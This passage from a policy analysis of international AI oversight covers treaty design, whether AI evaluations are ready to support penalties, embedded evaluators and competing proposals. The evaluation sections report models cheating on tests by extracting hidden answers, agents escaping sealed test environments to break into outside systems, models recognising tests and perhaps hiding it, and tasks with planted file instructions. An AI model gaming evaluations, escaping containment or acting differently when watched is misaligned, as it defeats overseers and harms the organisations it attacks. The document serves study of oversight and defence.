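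That design is worth copying because being ready early would bring enforcement forward, while being late could delay it only up to a limit. However, the Commission's version depended on whether supporting documents were available, not on whether anyone had shown that they worked. Requiring the test's false-alarm rate to stay below a set limit would avoid this problem, but evaluators could measure that rate only on models whose status they already knew. A government that expected to lose from enforcement could dispute the choice of models or tell its developers not to supply any. An independent panel would therefore have to decide whether the test was ready, and be able to count a refusal to cooperate against whoever refused.

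If every member had to agree that the test was ready, a single member could delay enforcement indefinitely. The test-ban treaty has this problem because all 44 states on its list must ratify it before it takes effect. Suppose each state independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying within ten years. The chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10 percent. If any 40 were enough, it would be about 93 percent. A unanimity rule can therefore block even a popular treaty, though these figures are only an illustration because real governments watch one another and don't decide independently.

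If fewer ratifications were required, an AI agreement could take effect without the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled. This meant it would cover most of the problem without making any named country's ratification essential. A similar rule based on computing power would work less well for AI, because the United States has well over a third of the world's advanced AI computing power and could block the agreement by not ratifying it.

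### Automatic triggers, reviews and provisional powers

Negotiators can also make enforcement the default, as they did with the Montreal Protocol's original 50 percent cut. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, agreed to stop it. If the cut had required consensus, a single government could have blocked it.

The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme prevented a Security Council veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participating country complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The procedure worked as its designers intended, but it could not make governments apply the sanctions,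 and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

An automatic penalty can also fail if governments can block the appointment of the people it depends on. The World Trade Organization adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. However, members choose appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the appeal court had too few judges to hear new cases. A country that loses a dispute can now prevent the ruling from being adopted by appealing to a court that has no judges. An AI body's enforcement could be blocked in the same way if a single government could veto its evaluators or its budget.

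Review clauses help a regime avoid locking in a bad rule, but they achieve little if members cannot act on what they learn. Expert panels assess the Montreal Protocol at least every four years. Members can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries, and national parliaments do not have to ratify the change. The Biological Weapons Convention also has regular review conferences, but they decide by consensus. The 2001 conference adjourned for a year after the United States proposed ending the mandate for the inspection talks.

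Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposed AI treaty whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit on training computation. Even annual meetings would be too slow if one member could block any change. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can revise the technical thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models, and a change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Such a power can also be used to loosen a rule, so an AI body might require stronger evidence to raise a threshold than to lower it.

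Provisional powers let a body act while governments are still arguing about the permanent rules. The test-ban organisation has run its monitoring stations provisionally for more than two decades, with budgets approved by its members, even though its treaty is not in force. This precedent is encouraging for a network of AI evaluators but less so for penalties, because governments could accept provisional monitoring for decades without ever accepting inspections.

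Provisional access is also easy to withdraw. In 2003 Iran agreed to act as if the Additional Protocol already bound it, which gave the IAEA's inspectors wider access. After the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran ended the arrangement, and inspectors lost some of their access at a time when they especially needed it.

Suppose an AI body had a provisional power to hold back a dangerous model for 60 days. If that power expired after three years unless all members renewed it, the government of the first developer whose model was held back could end it by refusing to renew it. The founders could instead let the power continue unless two-thirds of members voted to remove it. A government could still leave the body, but it would lose access to the other members' incident reports and test results, and perhaps to their markets. Within the 60 days, the evaluators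 would also have to produce a result that other governments were willing to defend.

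## Are AI standards and evaluations ready to support penalties?

If an AI body held back a model for 60 days, the developer's lawyers would immediately ask what the evaluators had measured and whether anybody else would get the same result. A test needs six things before it can support a penalty:

- an agreed definition of a breach;
- results that another evaluator could repeat;
- a known rate of errors, especially false alarms;
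- evaluators who are independent of the developer;
- enough access to reach a sound conclusion;
- a way to appeal.

A police breath test has all six, more or less. In England and Wales the limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. To allow for error, the police use the lower of two readings and generally don't charge a driver below 40. A driver can still dispute the result in court. AI evaluators are far from this for some rules but quite close for others.

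### One model, two scores

A model's test score can depend heavily on the software around it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9 percent with another on the same day in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the controls and the goal by trying things. The games don't test for anything dangerous.

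The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With them, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when set to use no extra reasoning, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

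If a treaty required a licence for any model that scored above 80 percent, Astra would need one under the second set-up but not under the first. Even if everyone used the Standard harness, the result could still depend on the reasoning setting. With a threshold of 50 percent, Astra would need a licence at the "high" setting, where it scored 54.8 percent, but not at "medium", where it scored 38.6 percent.

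Both harnesses are valid, and ARC Prize now reports results from each. It uses the Standard one to compare companies on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with its provider's own tools. A regulator worried about misuse should probably care more about the second result, since criminals will use the best tools they can get. Getting that result, however, makes the evaluator depend on the developer's software. OpenAI had good reason to help Astra score well on a famous benchmark, but a developer would have a reason to supply worse software if a high score led to a licensing requirement or a ban.

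Officials could also compare scores from different test set-ups. OpenAI had already shown that the set-up affected the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Yet when Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 percent score with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

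### How should an evaluator score a cheat?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

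METR (2026) published three estimates, which depend on how it scored the cheating. The 24-hour threshold in the last column is only an illustration.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
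| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Choosing one of these rules in advance would remove only part of the uncertainty, because both published intervals include 24 hours. The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR's usual rule makes sense for testing whether a model can do the work it was given. But a model that cheats more gets a lower score under this rule, so if a legal duty depended on the score, a developer might avoid the duty because its model cheated. Finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and it may be the kind of skill that worries regulators.

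METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but a body would be in an awkward position if it relied on a developer's own scores to decide whether to penalize that developer.

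The choice of method matters less when a model is far from the threshold. All three estimates for Sol, and the lower ends of both intervals, are well above four hours, so a body with a four-hour threshold could have said that Sol had crossed it without settling the argument about cheating. The body could allow a margin for error and treat a threshold as crossed only if the model exceeded it under every accepted method. It would run more tests on models with mixed results. But a threshold low enough to give clear answers would also catch many harmless models, so it would be better suited to triggering closer examination than to imposing a fine.

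### What governments learned by testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has tried to find out how much these choices matter. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the network's ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

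The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, a study of how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents, and every member except the United States took part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published test, so the network has published no joint results on any of today's leading models.

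The third exercise used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send somebody's money or data elsewhere. Refusing counted as a pass on malicious tasks and a failure on innocent ones (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). An agent also failed if it carried out even part of a harmful request.

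In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and then people who knew the languages did. The AI judges disagreed with the people on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks, and were more lenient in most languages. The people could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

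Errors of this size could easily change a verdict. Suppose people would pass a model on 45 of 100 tasks, and an AI judge disagrees with them on 23. If the AI judge wrongly passes 18 tasks and wrongly fails five, the model's score rises to 58. Under a rule that required a score of 50, the model would fail if people judged it and pass if the AI did. People make mistakes too, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a task asks for can be subjective. A body that had to test every new model in several languages would also struggle without AI judges.

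Britain led the part on hacking. British, Australian and EU evaluators first ran two models with the same settings, to make sure their results were consistent, and then varied the settings. One model became less accurate as they increased the randomness of its answers, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. A standard that fixed one level of randomness for everybody could therefore favour some developers' models, even though it would look fair.

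The evaluators also found faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed. A more capable model could probably have worked around the faults, but they may have made the two models look weaker than they were. A body testing for dangerous abilities could miss a breach this way. UK AISI recommends reading the records of each run to check that success was possible, and considering whether to exclude tasks spoiled by the environment. It also suggests testing settings on a few tasks before the full test.

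Few of the members could have repeated the whole exercise. Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests, and France and South Korea ran variations. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and judged the answers in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. They found no such record for Canada either, so national income does not explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

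The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan evaluators were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they were using a scoring system that Singapore had built. If a penalty depended on such a score, the Kenyan government could say the score looked wrong but might be unable to rerun the test.

### What the institutes can demand

Money explains part of the difference. Britain put an initial £100 million into the forerunner of its institute in 2023, while Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. These start-up budgets suggest how unequal the institutes were from the beginning, though current staffing probably matters more. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) predicted that Japan's institute would rely on other countries' evaluations, since it had announced that it would do no research and development. According to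 Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

Most institutes, however well funded, still need a developer's agreement to access its model. The EU is the main exception. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and fine a provider that refuses.

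### The missing standards

International standards for frontier models are least developed in measurement and testing, where penalties would most depend on them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that the main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had worked mostly on terminology and general AI standards. They had begun to cover risk management, but standards for measuring and testing AI needed more work. Committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

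The same paper suggests using different groups for different standards. A small group of like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds fairly quickly, though these would have less legitimacy than thresholds set by a global body. The United States and China might start with incident response plans, which require less agreement on values. Some work could then proceed without the slowest members, but a threshold that China had no part in writing would be a poor basis for penalising a Chinese developer.

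The network completed its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define what a test measures, make results comparable and keep proper records. Without these records, an appeal panel could not tell whether a low score came from the model or from a mistake in the set-up.

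But the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what is out of scope:

- tests of agents;
- red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave;
- studies of how much a model helps people to do something;
- tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do;
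- the interpretation of results.

A government that wanted to know whether a model could break into a hospital's computers, or help an amateur make a pathogen, would need several of these. The network sensibly started with the simpler tests and plans to give particular attention to agents next. So far, its members have agreed on good practices for evaluators, but not on a test that could decide whether a developer had broken a rule.

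### When a test escapes

In 2026 some tests caused the kind of harm they were supposed to detect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments meant to be sealed off, and then entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

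An AI body would therefore have to check an evaluator's containment before letting it test a model's hacking ability, particularly with safeguards off. Money and expertise do not guarantee that containment will work, since it failed at two of the best-resourced developers. Evaluators would also need the same duty as developers to report escapes.

Strict rules on containment would probably exclude smaller institutes and leave testing to the countries that already dominate it. Governments could reduce this problem by sharing a few secure test sites. Evaluators from Kenya, for example, could choose their own tasks there, watch the model run and take home the scores without building a secure site in Nairobi.

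Testers can also prevent harm by simulating parts of the test. In the third joint exercise, the agents used simulated tools that only appeared to send money or publish messages. But a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation group, points to the system cards (safety reports that developers publish with their models) for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. All four models speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding this awareness, so a model may have recognized a test even if it doesn't mention it.

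Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers helped expose the scheme by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, which made it easier to assign blame. But an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, and its developer might not know.

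For AI, the equivalent of measuring on the road would be monitoring models in real use as well as in tests. The British institute has begun to study how the two differ. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour than Sol, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result would then be hard to interpret, so a body could not safely use it to clear the developer.

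### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could avoid some of these problems. They can look at a model's training, read the company's monitoring records and ask staff what went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outsiders access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI.

More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argued that evaluators should control what they write and should disclose the terms of their access. They also argued that evaluators should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

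On the day the letter came out, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as an evaluator. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out, so the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic came closer to meeting that condition in October, when it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results.

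OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four outside groups:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
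- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the policy writer Mowshowitz approves of the groups OpenAI chose but argues that the company has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). According to the same report, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an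 approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Some of the restrictions are reasonable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule on interviews is more of a problem, because Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That would alert the public, but a body considering a penalty could do little with a finding whose main evidence the accused company had declined to confirm.

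METR worked under a similar constraint when it tested Sol. It says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information, but that the company's review did not change what METR concluded. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Employees also need to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious, and a public body would need to legally protect people who answer its evaluators' questions.

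It would also have to decide who pays. The Council on Foreign Relations article on an American regulator compares company-funded evaluation with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated. It proposes that only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. That would at least keep developers from paying the people who set the thresholds.

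No international panel hears appeals from developers that think an evaluation was wrong. OpenAI's programme has a procedure for disputes with its assessors, but that is a private arrangement about their work. A developer facing a penalty would want the evaluators to repeat the test on exactly the same version of the model. It would also want to see the questions, which it could use to train its next model to pass. A panel could guard against this by showing the questions only to an independent expert and keeping a second set for the repeat test.

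### What could a body check now?

The evidence supports penalties for some duties much sooner than for others.

| Duty | What evaluators would check | Ready to support a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Whether the document exists and covers the required subjects | Yes |
| Report incidents by a deadline | When the developer found out and when it reported | Yes, for incidents that come to light |
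| Give evaluators access | Whether they received each item on an agreed list | Yes, once the list exists |
| Keep test records and old versions of models | Whether the developer can produce them | Yes |
| Follow the published protocol | Internal records and interviews with staff | Partly, if evaluators can get inside |
| Contain agents during tests | Whether specified controls were in place | Partly; the controls may still fail |
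| Stay below a capability level | Test scores that vary with the method | Only when a model is far above the level |
| Behave as safely in use as in tests | Comparisons between tests and real use | No |

The duties at the top are easy to check, but some would not change much on their own. For instance, a developer could publish a vague protocol and follow it faithfully.

Giving evaluators access is the most valuable duty that a body could enforce early, because they need it to check compliance with the duties that are partly ready for enforcement and to improve the tests for the rest. Access also lets evaluators prove that a developer failed to run a required test, used only the set-up that gave the lower score, or destroyed the records, even when they cannot prove that its model is below a dangerous level of hacking ability. A body could penalise any of these failures without deciding how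 dangerous the model was.

The rule would have to be more precise than the promises made in September. The term "employee-like access" is vague enough that OpenAI has already described the access it gives its assessors as deep, while critics complain that the assessors cannot read internal messages. An enforceable rule would specify which versions of a model evaluators can test, whether they can remove its safeguards, which records they can read, whom they can interview in private, and how soon the company must give them access, in days.

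## What order do the proposals for an AI body follow?

A right to read a company's test records or interview its staff is of little use unless an institution can exercise it. Between 2023 and late 2026, researchers, governments and company executives proposed about a dozen arrangements for overseeing AI internationally. Nearly all include shared standards and outside testing. They differ more on what should happen to a developer or government that ignores the results, and several leave this open.

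### Capacity first

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both worked with the UN's AI advisory body. The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would also give the existing network of national testing institutes a global home, but it would not license every model.

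Under this proposal, the agency would start as a coalition of willing governments, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, because waiting for every country to agree would lead to paralysis. It would build its legitimacy over time. The proposal treats the United States and China as indispensable in the long run but would not wait for either to begin. It identifies the main conflict as the one between governments and companies, since every government depends on technology that private developers build with little public supervision.

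Chesterman and Hall argue that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority, but the agency they propose would have no authority over developers. National regulators would have to provide that authority, and most countries, they point out, cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI. If a new regulator in Ghana learned from the agency that a model had failed a safety test, the regulator would still have to confront the developer alone.

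The leaders who signed the September 2026 call, which the President of Finland published, divided the work differently. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They wanted governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluation. They asked UN members only to "explore" creating an institution. They don't explain who would make the testing mandatory before that institution exists.

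The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, as well as non-Western countries such as Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. By a UN summit that November, the number of countries had grown to 32, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

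Nearly all the companies that build the most capable models are based outside Iceland, so Iceland gives up almost nothing by asking that frontier models undergo testing. Its signature is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept if the rules constrained an Icelandic company. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment.

In mid-September, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling an AI safety body on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers the following week. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned", meaning they did what they were supposed to do.

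A board that tested AI models itself would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. It would need its own evaluators, secure computers and access agreements with developers. If it left the testing to its members, many would have little to contribute.

The Financial Stability Board started quickly. The G20 created it in April 2009, at the height of a crisis, by enlarging the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed for ten years. Canada and its partners could build an AI body from the network of testing institutes in the same way, so they wouldn't have to recruit a staff and agree on basic methods at the same time.

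So far they have not agreed to do either. In November Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, 2026, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*). On 3 December Solomon said he wanted something set up "very quickly", but when reporters asked whether the board would definitely exist, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026). In September, when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he had pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

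### A year to write a framework

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the closing press conference, dpa-AFX reported, he called on them to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do without coming close to developing one within a year.

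Guterres wanted countries to produce comparable assessments, use common terms, learn from one another's serious incidents, and get better at testing AI in local conditions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). The framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that cooperation should make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model".

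One statistic from the summit is a good reason for starting this way. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers in a poor country, the hospital might have nobody to call. Penalising the developer would not change that unless any fine went towards a response team.

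Guterres has proposed a global fund to build this capacity, with initial pledges of around $3 billion. But according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal that named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments. It is also unclear which governments will formally support the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

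The framework's purpose is also very broad. Gill stressed that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in the most advanced models. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, told the summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Both points are good reasons to help countries run their own tests. But most people who can check a chatbot's Haitian Creole cannot judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, so a body with a small budget would have to choose which kind of expert to hire first.

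### Penalties in the design

Other proposals include consequences from the start. In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed a scheme for certifying countries. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and deny those countries specialised chips. The certifying organisation would not need to impose fines, because the risk of losing trade would give governments a reason to seek certification.

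These import controls would be hard to apply. If a furniture maker in an uncertified country uses a local AI model to design its chairs, a customs officer can have the wood tested to find out where it grew, but can't tell from a chair which model helped design it. Importers would have to rely on declarations from suppliers who have an obvious reason to lie. Controls on chips and on direct sales of AI services would be easier, because there are fewer sellers and they keep records.

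Scholefield and colleagues suggest a treaty that would act more directly on the developer. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would trigger audits of the model and of the company's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because the institutes would have this power from the first day but could use it only after an audit had gone badly.

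This order suits a fast-moving technology, since governments would not need to negotiate a new power after finding a dangerous model. But the institutes would have to decide what counts as unacceptable before they have agreed on tests for agents or for how much a model helps an attacker. Their early decisions would depend heavily on expert judgement. That might justify a short pause, but a developer facing a long one would have a strong case for appeal.

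Shlomit Wagman, the former head of Israel's financial intelligence unit, also chaired the FATF's risk group. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, sets out four steps based on that experience:

1. Governments agree on broad norms for the risks that already worry nearly everyone.
2. They turn the norms into criteria for real-world outcomes.
3. Independent panels, with members from the public and private sectors, assess companies and states against the criteria.
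4. Those that comply gain trust and access to markets, while the rest face rising costs.

Wagman prefers outcomes to technical requirements because the requirements would be obsolete within months. The worry is reasonable, but the FATF itself worked in nearly the opposite order. It first assessed whether countries had particular laws, and it rated effectiveness separately only from 2013. Assessors can tell fairly easily whether a developer has a procedure for shutting down a runaway agent, but they may have to wait for an accident to find out whether it works. The FATF's record also gives more support to her claim that its pressure changed laws than to her broader claim that it changed behaviour at scale.

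She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a larger coalition, such as the G20, to enforce the rules. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI a priority, according to Libnanews. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which would make any agreement there more useful but probably much harder to reach, because the G20 works by consensus.

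### Red lines and closed markets

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them enforceable. The campaign's examples of possible red lines included bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. CeSIA, which later criticised the Paris Call, helped to organise the campaign.

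With less than a month until the deadline, governments had achieved little. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call set a red line, and the Bridgetown summit left military AI off its agenda. In Geneva, diplomats who have long discussed limits on autonomous weapons had just extended their talks to 2028. The deadline may still have made the subject harder to ignore. But the campaigners asked for prohibitions and enforcement in the same agreement, which gave governments that could accept the prohibitions alone a reason to keep negotiating over enforcement.

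Closing markets could be quicker because each government already controls its own. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with EU members, should open their markets only to developers that meet agreed safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. According to the PYMNTS summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), LaForge and Orr also want governments to share testing facilities, report incidents through a common system, and set red lines at an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

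The plan therefore builds capacity and applies pressure at the same time. Governments could require developers to take the tests almost immediately, but they would have to wait for better tests before setting a pass mark.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron proposed an even simpler condition: companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before entering markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by then.

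Developers that sign the Paris Call commit to disclosing their models' known risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate them, creating ways to interrupt a model's operation, and strengthening internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

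Macron's condition could start immediately, because checking a signature doesn't require a laboratory. It would do little by itself, since a careless developer could sign and carry on as before. Governments could give the signature some value by withdrawing market access from any signatory that turned evaluators away. The penalty would then be based on a promise the developer had made publicly, and the breach would be fairly easy to prove.

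Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an off switch as a condition of purchase, so that her government can stop using an AI system it has bought. She also thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Even a small country could try to secure the switch through a purchase contract, but the switch would not help against an agent someone else owns. Making a foreign laboratory pay might require a court whose rulings the laboratory would obey.

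| Proposal | What comes first | Who may join | Who evaluates | What follows non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency (Chesterman and Hall) | Evidence, standards and help for regulators | A coalition, then more countries | National institutes, with the agency's support | Left to national regulators |
| September 2026 call | Company testing and common standards | UN members | Independent evaluators | Not stated; states meet if a model crosses a capability threshold |
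| Technology stability board | Testing before release | Not settled; Canada has approached G7 and G20 ministers | The board | Not settled |
| UN risk-management framework | Common terms and comparable assessments | UN members | Independent reviewers | Not stated |
| Certification of countries (Trager and others) | A standard for national regulators | Countries that meet it | An international organisation | Loss of trade with certified countries |
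| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A computing limit that triggers audits | Countries that join the treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |
| FATF-style system (Wagman) | Shared norms | A broad coalition, such as the G20 | Public and private experts | Rising costs and lost market access |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Prohibitions | All governments | Not settled | Enforcement, in a form still to negotiate |
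| Middle-power coalition (LaForge and Orr) | Market conditions and shared testing | Middle powers | Independent auditors | No access to members' markets |
| Paris Call with Macron's condition | Agreement to principles | Governments and companies | Qualified independent experts | No market access for companies that refuse to sign |

Except for Macron's condition, the proposals by governments and the UN leave out penalties, while most of those by researchers and campaigners include them. Governments may not want penalties, or, as Fearon's theory suggests, they may leave them out because they would have to bargain over them, which researchers don't have to do. The omission makes it hard to tell which governments are delaying enforcement until they have the capacity and which hope to avoid it altogether.

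### The American objections

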